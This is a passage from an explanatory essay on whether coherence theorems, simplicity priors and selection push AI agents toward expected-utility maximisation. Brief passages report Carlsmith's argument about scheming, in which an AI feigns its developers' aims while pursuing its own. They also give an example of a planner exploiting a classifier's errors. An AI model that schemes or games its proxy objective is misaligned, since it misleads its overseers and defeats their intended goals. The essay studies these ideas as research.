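| Result | What it establishes | Why it does not imply premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent has an expected-utility representation exactly when it meets the four conditions | It has nothing to do with dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar representations under other conditions; Savage derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same |
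| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It does not concern preferences |
| Dutch books | Sure losses for agents that break the probability rules or update their beliefs in a non-standard way | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

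The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest. Yudkowsky names it, along with Cox's theorem, as one of the serious results behind his informal examples. Suppose that carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 in rain and 6 in sun, going without has 0 and 10, and holding a newspaper overhead has 3 and 5. The umbrella is the best choice if the chance of rain is above one third, and going without is best if it is below. The newspaper is never best, because the umbrella beats it in both kinds of weather. However, this example assumes that every outcome has a numerical utility. An agent that could not compare staying dry with having its hands free would have no such utilities, so the theorem would not apply to it.

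Omohundro's derivation has the same gap. According to Thornley, it omits completeness and so wrongly assumes that preferences without cycles must form a ranking.

Oliver Habryka replied to Thornley that a coherence theorem is any result that derives a property of agents from principles they follow, so such theorems obviously exist. He also doubted that anyone believes advanced AI must fit expected utility perfectly, since a very powerful system could violate the axioms in some trivial case that never comes up. Thornley accepted the broader definition but said that premise 1 was still false. He is denying the fairly weak claim that every agent without an expected-utility representation would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation, whether or not that situation ever arises.

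Money pumps could support that claim where the theorems do not, but they require assumptions about how agents choose. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most careful set of pumps in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Completeness is the crucial condition because his arguments for the other three all assume it.

### Leading an agent from A+ to A

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. In Thornley's example, an agent cannot compare a Fabergé egg (A) with a long-lost wedding album (B). The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar (A+) to the egg alone, but cannot compare A+ with the album either.

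The agent starts with A+. A trader offers B for A+, and the agent may accept, because it does not prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and again the agent may accept. It now has A, the egg without the dollar, although it knew both offers in advance and could have kept A+. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference, this happens a quarter of the time.

Unlike the pump with the free apple, this one is not forcing, because the agent can refuse either swap without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes that agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A+ for B will refuse A and keep B. No money pump for completeness can work against an agent that follows the rule.

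Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that could see both options coming would not have turned down X to reach them.

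Gustafsson has a forcing pump for completeness, but it needs stronger assumptions. He argues that an agent holding B cannot be irrational to accept A, since it does not prefer B to A. This relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. But going from A+ to B to A is irrational as a whole, and Gustafsson assumes that any irrational sequence contains at least one irrational choice, so giving up A+ must have been irrational. A rational agent must therefore always choose A+ over a position where its only options are A and B. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a sequence in which an agent with incomplete preferences cannot avoid a loss.

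Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, but the coherence argument depends on a prediction about behaviour. Thornley points out that separability would then have to mean that advanced agents' choices do not depend on what they have turned down. Any agent that remembers its past options and follows his rule is a counterexample. The pump against the forward-looking fruit shopper also relies on separability, so the shopper too could escape by remembering a plan. But his plan would have to include choosing something he likes less, such as an apple when he prefers a quince. The agent with the album never has to do this.

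### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a formal version of this defence. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works against it, and opportunistic if it also avoids pumps that permit a loss. He requires that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contain a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Under certainty, an agent that meets this condition is unexploitable even if it never looks ahead, as long as it discards options it likes less than others and any option exactly as good as a discarded one.

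To be opportunistic as well, the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, which Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now, unless another currently acceptable plan was strictly better at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that reasons backwards with this rule never accepts a foreseeable sure loss or passes up a foreseeable sure gain. This also holds under uncertainty, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

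The rule might still lead the agent to act, after enough choices, as if it had complete preferences, but Petersen shows that this has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as eggs and albums, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Then its choice always stays arbitrary among at least one option from each group, even if it later meets options it had never considered. His proof for unforeseen options assumes transitive preferences and no chance events.

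In a comment, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan, perhaps arbitrarily, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. Charlie Steiner and Lucius Bushnaq similarly argued, about Thornley's rule, that decision theory is about outward behaviour, and that an agent with a memory and gaps in its preferences looks from the outside like one with complete preferences.

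Within a single run, this is largely right. An agent that gave up A+ for the album and now refuses A behaves just like one that values the album most. But an observer who could restart the agent many times would see a difference. The agent would always choose A+ over A, but it would sometimes choose B over A+ and sometimes A+ over B, and its choices between B and A would vary in the same way. No utility function fits this pattern, because B would have to be exactly as good as both A+ and A. Bales, who is interested only in modelling behaviour, suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose, although he doesn't argue the point in detail.

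### Whether incomplete preferences become complete

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to close them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others.

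Suppose that on 40 of 120 occasions they hold a mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy, which John vetoes. On the other 80 they hold an anchovy pizza and are offered pepperoni, which David vetoes. If John gives up his veto and David gives up his on a random half of the occasions, they swap 40 mushroom pizzas for anchovy and, on average, 40 anchovy for pepperoni. They then end up with an average of 80 anchovy and 40 pepperoni pizzas, instead of 80 anchovy and 40 mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell show that a randomised agreement can achieve this whenever preferences have the same structure as A+, A and B, and infer that only the preferences of a utility maximiser are stable.

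Whether an agent with gaps in its preferences should accept such an agreement depends on how it compares gambles. On each occasion, the agreement either changes nothing or replaces one pizza with another that the pair cannot compare with it. So by their joint preferences, it improves the overall distribution of outcomes but not the outcome on any one occasion. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that in this type of conflict, an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes, even if it cannot compare the outcomes case by case. If they are right, Wentworth and Lorell's agreement is an improvement by the agent's own standards.

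Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only agents that swap when they strictly prefer the new option. Such an agent, holding A, will refuse B even if it could later trade B for A+. An agent that compares whole sequences of trades would foresee the trade for A+ and accept B. Wentworth answered that real agents usually don't know which trades are coming. An agent that must choose between A and B without knowing the later trades can't rule out sequences in advance.

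But another of Thornley's examples shows that uncertainty alone does not favour complete preferences. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, and that A+ and B+ are improved versions of them. In one scenario, choosing B would later allow the agent to get A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other, choosing A would later allow it to get B+, so choosing B is a mistake. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the agent errs half the time whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin. If the A+ scenario has a probability of 60%, always choosing B cuts the error rate to 40%. The agent therefore has an incentive to complete its preferences only if it does not know which trade it will be offered and one kind is more likely than the other. Someone who designs or trains an agent for a particular market might well know that one kind is more likely.

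### Whether advanced agents avoid exploitation

Premise 2 is about what people, selection and AI systems themselves will do to make advanced agents competent. In his essay *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky made explicit that the prediction applies to agents that have been optimised enough, and that it concerns how they look to us.

Bales accepts that optimisation will probably make agents less exploitable, but doubts that it will make them entirely unexploitable. A vulnerability does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. An adversary who fails to find a money pump can still use lies, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market, as people already do. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic group preferences even when every member has a consistent ranking.

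Removing every vulnerability would also take a lot of effort that could instead make the agent better at something else, such as reasoning about finance. Exact expected-utility maximisation is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, though good approximations may be feasible. Bales therefore thinks that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He predicts only that optimisation will push advanced agents towards approximating expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations that they often meet and in which others are likely to exploit them.

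### The pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, also describes a pressure toward coherence rather than a guarantee of it. She identifies three ways it could work: an agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may correct it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors.

Grace illustrates the pressure with an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes, which wastes $52 a year compared with the original membership. An outside observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly these purchases. But if the program is internally motivated by preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, those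 motives give it reason to change. Grace expects that such changes would usually produce a less wasteful, and so more goal-directed, version of the same agent.

Grace says she does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also leaves open whether a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

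The fruit shopper shows why this question is difficult. After three swaps, he has the same apple and three fewer pennies, which he dislikes. But he was happy to pay for each swap, and by his current preferences, refusing any of them would have been a mistake. Bales describes an agent with cyclic preferences that designs a successor. To make the successor transitive, the agent has to remove or reverse one of its own preferences, and the successor may then pay for something the agent likes less. The shopper also can't tell from his loss which preference to change, because reversing any one of the three breaks the cycle, and each reversal puts a different fruit at the top of his ranking.

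He therefore has a reason to reform only if he cares more about the total result than about the individual swaps, and even then it is a reason to adopt some ranking, not any particular one. If his makers want to keep the money, they have a simpler reason to reform him. Agents with gaps in their preferences have less reason to change, because they can avoid foreseeable losses by following Thornley's rule. However, Thornley concedes that they also seem to have no reason to keep their gaps, because closing one would not lead them to do anything they currently disprefer.

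### Which agents the filter leaves

If agents face every relevant trade, value only what they end up with, and do not bind themselves to plans they will later dislike, the filter removes cyclic preferences. For agents with complete preferences, it also removes violations of independence. Violations of continuity remain. Incomplete preferences remain if agents remember what they have turned down and know which trades are coming, but may disappear if agents do not know this and the trades are lopsided. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that, under otherwise standard axioms, a convex set of expected utilities represents incomplete preferences, instead of a single one. Roughly, such an agent prefers one option to another when it has higher expected utility under every member of the set.

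The result depends heavily on completeness. The table below extends the earlier count of agents that may have no preference between some items. Its last column shows how many patterns fit a utility function if we treat a missing preference as indifference.

| Items | All patterns | Without cycles | Transitive | Fit a utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 25 | 19 | 13 |
| 4 | 729 | 543 | 219 | 75 |
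| 5 | 59,049 | 29,281 | 4,231 | 541 |

For three items, the six transitive patterns that fit no utility function are all versions of the A+, A and B case. For five items, a filter that removes only cycles leaves 29,281 patterns, of which fewer than 2% fit a utility function. If the filter also removes every other violation of transitivity, 13% of the remaining patterns fit one. Under this prior, most agents that pass the filter are therefore not utility maximisers, unless something also fills the gaps in their preferences.

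Agents are also unlikely to meet every relevant trade. In an example with ten items, there are two kinds of agents with complete preferences: coin-tossers, and the earlier agents that follow a ranking with a 5% error rate. Traders test each agent on twelve sets of three items, no two of which share a pair of items, and eliminate it if they find a cycle. About 3% of the coin-tossers survive, compared with 56% of the agents with underlying rankings. If both kinds were equally likely at the start, a survivor would have about a 95% chance of being an agent with a ranking. But around 70% of those survivors still have a cycle among the untested sets.

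## Simplicity priors: whether short descriptions favour coherent agents

In the trading example with ten items, coin-tossers and agents with an underlying ranking were equally common before anyone traded. That starting mix was arbitrary, and a different one would have left different survivors. A simplicity prior sets the mix by giving more weight to agents with shorter descriptions. We might expect this to favour coherent agents, because one ranking takes less space to write down than a long list of unrelated choices.

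### The universal prior

Suppose someone types a program into a computer by tossing a fair coin for each binary digit. A particular program of ℓ bits then appears with probability 2^(−ℓ). If the computer is universal, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can run, the resulting distribution over behaviour is the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, write it as a weighted sum over programs:

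M(outputs | inputs) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(d)) · d(outputs | inputs).

Here d is a program that gives a probability for each possible next output, and ℓ(d) is its length. If some program describes the agent correctly, the sum includes it, so M is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that program gives. An observer who predicts with M therefore does almost as well as one who knew the program from the start. For a 30-bit program, the total extra penalty over any number of choices is at most 30 bits, the same as the penalty for being unable to predict 30 coin tosses. No computer can calculate M exactly, so practical uses rely on approximations.

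### Ten items in bits

The number of bits needed to pick out one pattern from a list of equally likely patterns is the base-2 logarithm of the length of the list. The earlier counts for ten items give these figures:

| What the description specifies | Possible patterns | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary preference for each pair | 2⁴⁵ | 45 |
| An ordering of the items | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| An expected-utility ranking of ten known lotteries over three outcomes | 90 | 6.5 |

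A given ordering is about 23 bits shorter when we write it as an ordering than when we list all 45 preferences, so it gets almost 10 million times as much weight. This is a weaker argument for coherence than it seems, because there are also almost 10 million times as many lists as orderings, which gives each group a total weight of one.

The part of the description that specifies how to read the rest determines whether lists or orderings are more common. Suppose every description starts with a code for its format. If the codes for "list" and "ordering" are equally long, half the agents have an ordering. If the code for "ordering" is ten bits longer, perhaps because it has to include a routine for looking up positions, only 1 agent in 1,025 has one. If it is ten bits shorter, 99.9% of agents have one.

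Still, this is very different from the coin-tossing prior, under which coherence becomes vanishingly rare as the number of items grows. Here the format code is the same length for a million items as for ten, so the share of agents with an ordering stays the same. This is possible because one ordering governs all the items, so choices in separate blocks are not independent.

Evidence can also outweigh a low prior probability. In the language where only 1 agent in 1,025 has an ordering written into it, suppose we observe an agent's choices from all 45 pairs and find no cycle. An agent with a written ordering is almost 10 million times as likely to produce this result as an agent with a random list. The odds that the observed agent has an ordering written into it are therefore more than 9,000 to 1.

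### Rules shorter than any ranking

Many programs are shorter than a typical ordering of ten items, and not all of them are coherent. "Do nothing" takes a few bits in most languages. It fits a utility function trivially, for instance one that rates the present state above everything else. "Take the left-hand option" is about as short, but it contradicts itself when positions change. An agent with this rule takes the apple over the pear when the apple is on the left, and the pear over the apple when someone swaps them. (If we count "an apple on the left" as a different outcome from "an apple on the right", the contradiction disappears, as it did for the fruit shopper.)

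A short rule can even produce the maximum number of cycles. Suppose eleven fruits are arranged in a circle, and an agent prefers whichever of two fruits lies one to five places clockwise of the other. This rule settles every pair and makes 55 of the 165 sets of three fruits cyclic, the maximum for eleven items. Settling each pair by coin toss would make about 41 sets cyclic on average. The rule fits in one line, while a typical ordering of eleven fruits takes 25 bits on top of its format code. A perfectly coherent rule, "Prefer the fruit that comes first in the alphabet", also fits in one line.

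A simplicity prior gives much of its weight to the shortest programs, so the coherent share depends heavily on which of these rules the language makes shortest. Defenders of the prior cite the invariance theorem, which *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) uses to make its measurements less dependent on notation. The theorem guarantees that the shortest descriptions of an object in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

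Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which a favourite description is the single digit 0 and every other description is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann add that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. A simplicity prior therefore makes coherence in large worlds possible, but it doesn't determine what share of agents are coherent until someone chooses a language.

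### Agents and devices

We can also ask whether a goal is the best short description of one particular system. Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of describing a system. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent description names a function that the system optimises. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, also just maps positions to moves, but writing down all its weights is much harder than writing "it wants to win at Go". A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

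The test gives the device and agent descriptions a prior probability of one half each, then applies Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour. Orseau and colleagues tried it on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rule tables. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate. Both models also allow for randomness.

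When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. The test also tolerates a lot of inefficiency. When a triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the odds were still nearly 100,000 to 1 that it was an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a purely reactive rule would rarely get there.

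The test can also recognise an agent that changes its goal. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. With fixed goals, the test favoured the device description by about a trillion to one, but when Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals occasionally, it favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. No fixed preference for one balloon explains this path well, so the test detects goal-directedness, not coherence over the whole run.

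The test gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device. But pure noise would have described its path better than either model, so here the test only picked the better of two poor descriptions.

Under the universal prior, unlike in these small models, a program can contain an interpreter that takes a goal and works out the best actions. Adding the interpreter turns any agent description into a device description, so if the interpreter takes 500 bits, the agent description can be at most 500 bits shorter than the shortest device description. Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalises computing time. But this penalises devices for their computation without penalising agents for their planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. They propose doubling the penalty on the length of the goal to compensate. The result again depends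 on how heavily someone penalises one kind of description relative to the other.

### Agency as the gap between a goal and what achieves it

An older measure, from Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, give the formula, which weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, objects that the choice of universal computer can change this score with no useful limit. She also objects that the measure takes the reward as given, because she wants one that finds the goal too.

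Her proposal compares the length of a goal with the length of the policies that serve it. For a policy π, it is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

U is a utility function and M is a universal computer whose universal prior stands for the agent's beliefs. The minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π does, given those beliefs. (Strictly, the outer maximum is a supremum, because no single choice may attain it.)

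If a goal and a set of beliefs together take 600 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 9,000 bits serves the goal as well as the policy in question, then the policy's agency is at least 8,400 bits. A reward function that rewards the agent for following its own policy takes about as many bits to write down as the policy, so the difference between the two is around zero. This is how Kosoy excludes the trivial reward functions that make every policy optimal. "Do nothing" is perfectly coherent but also scores close to zero, because the agency of a computable policy can't exceed the length of its description by more than a constant.

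AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is at the other extreme. It begins with the universal prior and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No program can do what AIXI does, so its agency is infinite. But a perfect chess player can score low if it makes the same moves as a program that searches every possible game, because that program is short. Kosoy intends to replace plain description length with measures that also count computing resources, which should give the chess player a higher score.

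Kosoy expects most policies to have little agency, and conjectures that if a computable procedure draws a policy using random bits, the policy's average agency is at most about the length of the procedure. Random bits can easily make a policy long, but the extra length is mostly noise that serves no short goal. If the conjecture is true, a procedure that takes 100 bits to describe would produce a policy with 10,000 or more bits of agency at most about 1% of the time. Nobody can yet compute this measure of agency for realistic systems, which is one reason Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use rewards on only a few states as a practical substitute for short goals.

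### Separating goals from irrationality

Both measures involve inferring a goal from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity is not enough to identify the goal if the agent may be irrational. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) is the policy we observe.

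Take the cleaning robot that cleans when charged and docks when flat. The sensible description is that it wants a clean floor and plans well. But at least three degenerate pairs also fit:

- The robot wants nothing, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- The robot wants to take exactly these actions in exactly these states, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
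- The robot hates taking exactly these actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that all three degenerate pairs have descriptions close to the shortest possible. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the robot gives the robot's policy, and each degenerate pair can be built from that policy with a short instruction. If these two steps add at most 100 bits in total and the shortest pair that fits takes 50,000, no degenerate pair takes more than 50,100.

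In a simplicity prior, a difference of 100 bits changes the probability by a factor of about 10³⁰, so the sensible pair could still be far more probable than the others if it were the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also conjecture that, for humans, the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one. A sensible account of a person has to include the exact size of each bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures and even within one person. These reasons are plausible for humans but weaker for a robot whose whole policy follows from a short goal and a standard planning routine.

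Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, for people and robots alike, every pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour has a mirror pair that fits too. The mirror pair has the opposite reward and a planner that reverses whatever reward it receives. The cleaning robot, for example, may want a dirty floor and choose the worst possible way to get one. Reversing both parts takes only a short instruction, so the two descriptions are similar in length. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes a perfectly rational agent from one that always chooses the worst action for its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, such as what counts as approximately rational, that can't be learned from observing behaviour.

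Kosoy, by contrast, thinks behaviour can reveal a utility function. Her measure rules out the degenerate pairs in which the reward is a copy of the policy, because such rewards are too long. It also rules out the mirror pair, because many very short policies would make the floor at least as dirty as the robot does. But this works only because the measure favours goals that the agent serves well, which in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms is a mild normative assumption. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be stable only for highly agentic policies and sees no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock. She notes that her first formal conjecture about the goal's uniqueness turned out to be false, although other versions may hold.

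### Search as compression

A goal can also be part of the mechanism that produces behaviour, and description length may matter there too. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training may favour systems that search for good actions, because a search procedure is a compressed form of a complex policy. The system stores an objective and uses it to work out what to do, instead of storing what to do in every situation.

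Suppose a delivery robot works on a floor of 10,000 squares and can move in four directions. A table with the best move from every square to one destination takes 20,000 bits, and a table for every possible destination takes 200 million. A planner can reach any destination using a map, which takes 10,000 bits if each square is either open or blocked, and a search routine of perhaps 5,000 bits. But if the robot only ever travels along one corridor, the rule "keep moving forward" is much shorter than the planner. Search gives a shorter description only when the task is varied enough that it saves more bits than the search routine takes.

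The researcher Alex Altair and others have tried to state this precisely as the agent structure problem, which is whether a policy that performs well in many environments must have the internal structure of an agent. Without a limit on length it need not, since a large enough table can match any planner on a finite task. A limit of 100,000 bits would exclude the delivery robot's full table but still allow a collection of shortcuts that gets the robot to nearly every destination by nearly the best route. The hard part is to prove that anything short and good enough must resemble a planner. Such a proof would not by itself establish von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, because Altair's idea of an agent is broader than an exact utility maximiser.

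The answer must also depend on the environment. Hernández-Orallo defines an environment as easy if many simple policies do well in it. In an easy environment, good performance under a length limit is poor evidence of planning, because many short reactive rules would also perform well.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that training would produce a general planner with a separate, replaceable goal. Quoting the AI researcher Beren Millidge, they argue that such a system has to keep information irrelevant to its present goal in case another goal requires it. A system trained for one task can drop that information and use shortcuts. In the delivery example, this argument applies to the corridor, and it weakens as the number of destinations grows.

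They also argue that a system that searches internally won't necessarily behave coherently. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As N grows, the system finds plans that exploit errors in the classifier, rather than cunning ways to avoid lawsuits. One such plan tells staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. This is a good objection to inferring a system's goal from a component's name. However, a system that always picks the plan with the lowest classifier score is still coherent with respect to that score, so the example mainly shows how far the system's effective goal can be from the intended one.

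### What neural networks favour

A neural network computes its output from a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A programmer who sets the weights at random draws a function from a prior that is far from uniform. The simplest case is a single artificial neuron with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. If all seven weights are negative, it outputs 0 for every input. With weights drawn symmetrically around zero, all seven are negative 1 time in 128. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven such inputs, so a uniform draw would produce this constant function about 3 times in 10³⁹.

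Larger networks have a similar bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues studied networks that compute functions of this kind. With random weights, a function with a short description was far more probable than a complex one. The bias was strong enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complex functions. When the researchers started networks in a chaotic regime, where small changes in the input have large effects, the bias weakened and the networks generalised less well from simple data.

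This bias favours simple functions, which need not represent coherent preferences. Suppose a neuron receives the sweetness of two fruits as input and selects the left one if w × (left sweetness) + v × (right sweetness) is above zero. If w and v are both positive, it always selects the left fruit, and if both are negative, it always selects the right. If the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, half of all such neurons make the same choice however sweet the fruits are.

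The other half respond to sweetness, but most of them also favour one side. Suppose a neuron is shown every pair from ten fruits with sweetness 1 to 10, with each of the 45 pairs in both positions. If w and v are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, its choices fit a single ranking about 3% of the time. If each of the 90 choices were a coin toss, they would fit one about 3 times in 10²¹. The bias towards simple functions therefore makes coherence far more common, but most of these neurons are still incoherent.

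A small change in design removes the incoherence. If the neuron applies the same weight to both fruits and compares the results, every random setting ranks fruits by sweetness, either from most to least sweet or the reverse. The network's architecture affects the result here, as the choice of language did for programs. These results are for untrained networks. Training would quickly remove a side bias if it caused errors on the training examples.

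### The dispute over counting arguments

The post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes a common form of reasoning: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. One example is "Almost all possible agents have cyclic preferences, so a trained agent probably has them." Belrose and Pope attack a different example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Carlsmith argued that many more goals would lead a system to scheme than would lead it to behave well in training for honest reasons.

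Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so more than 10^430,000,000 functions fit all 992 training examples. Almost all of these functions get most other sums wrong. If counting functions were a good guide, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to generalise. Networks can represent the bad functions too, so that doesn't explain the result. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well.

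Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If every orientation of a die were equally likely, rather than every face, the die would often come to rest on a corner. Similarly, the share of transitive agents depends on whether we count patterns of preference or rankings.

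Several replies in the comments accept that the count over functions fails but defend a corrected version. One commenter argues that we should count settings of the network's weights instead of functions, because simpler functions correspond to more settings. This explains why the addition network generalised, and it turns the count into a simplicity prior. Another commenter described counting and simplicity as equivalent. For instance, if a program needs only 20 of its 30 bits, the other ten can take any value, so it appears 1,024 times among the 30-bit programs, while a program that needs all 30 appears once.

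A critic of these replies asked why the number of possibilities still matters once each one has a weight. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The defenders answered that, under every reasonable weighting they could think of, most of the weight falls on goals that people would not want. That may be so, but it is a claim about particular weightings and needs a separate argument. It also doesn't establish whether typical systems are coherent, since a system can pursue an unwanted goal with perfect consistency.

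Belrose and Pope are equally doubtful about arguments from simplicity. If "simple" just means short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, calling a hypothesis simple only restates that it is likely. If it means something else, we need evidence that training favours it. They mention one measured bias, towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. For an agent that chooses between fruits, such a bias could favour scoring each fruit with a smooth function, but it could just as well favour always taking the fruit on the left.

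The critic's own example came from a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A network trained on this game learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a few percent of the training episodes, the network learned to go to the coin. "Go right" and "go to the coin" are both short, coherent rules, and the training data determined which one the network learned.

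## Selection: evolutionary and market models, and the choices of animals and people

Weighting agents by a simplicity prior requires choosing a language first. Natural selection and market competition remove the need for that choice, because an agent's weight is its share of the survivors. Levine gives the usual argument that this favours coherence: money pumps leave their victims poorer, so competition may in time select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way.

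How quickly selection removes inconsistent choices depends on how much and how often they reduce the number of offspring. Suppose two types of forager are equally common, and one leaves 1% fewer offspring each generation because its choices are inconsistent. Its share of the population falls to 27% after 100 generations and below 1% after 500. If the inconsistency has this effect in only one generation out of every 100, the inconsistent type still makes up 49% of the population after 500 generations.

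### A bet that favours one utility function

Betting is the clearest model of survival. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet on heads pays even money. Each bettor in a large population stakes a fixed fraction of her wealth on every flip.

| Stake | Change in expected wealth per bet | Typical long-run change per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +1.5% |
| 20% | +4% | +2.0% |
| 40% | +8% | −0.2% |
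| 100% | +20% | Ruin |

Staking everything maximises expected wealth. After 20 bets, bettors who stake everything have on average 38 times their starting money, compared with 2.2 times for those who stake 20%. But this average comes from about 4 bettors in 100,000, who each have more than a million times their starting money, while the rest have nothing.

To see which stake does best in the long run, let f be the fraction staked. After N bets and W wins, a bettor's wealth has been multiplied by (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^(N−W). W/N settles near 0.6, so the logarithm of her wealth grows by about

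0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest at f = 0.2. After 1,000 bets, someone who stakes 20% will typically have over 160 times as much as someone who stakes 10%, and the gap keeps growing. The expression is also the expected logarithm of wealth after a single bet, so the bettors who come to own nearly everything behave as if their utility were the logarithm of their wealth. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived this rule in 1956, and it is now known as the Kelly criterion.

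However, the utility function that selection favours depends on how winners reproduce. Suppose an all-in bettor who wins divides her doubled money between two heirs, and every heir then bets on a separate coin. Out of 100 such bettors, 60 leave two heirs and 40 leave none, so a large clan grows by 20% a round. A clan that stakes 20% grows by only 4%. Here selection favours maximising expected wealth, the policy that ruined almost everyone before. If all the heirs bet on the same coin instead, the first tails wipes out the all-in clan.

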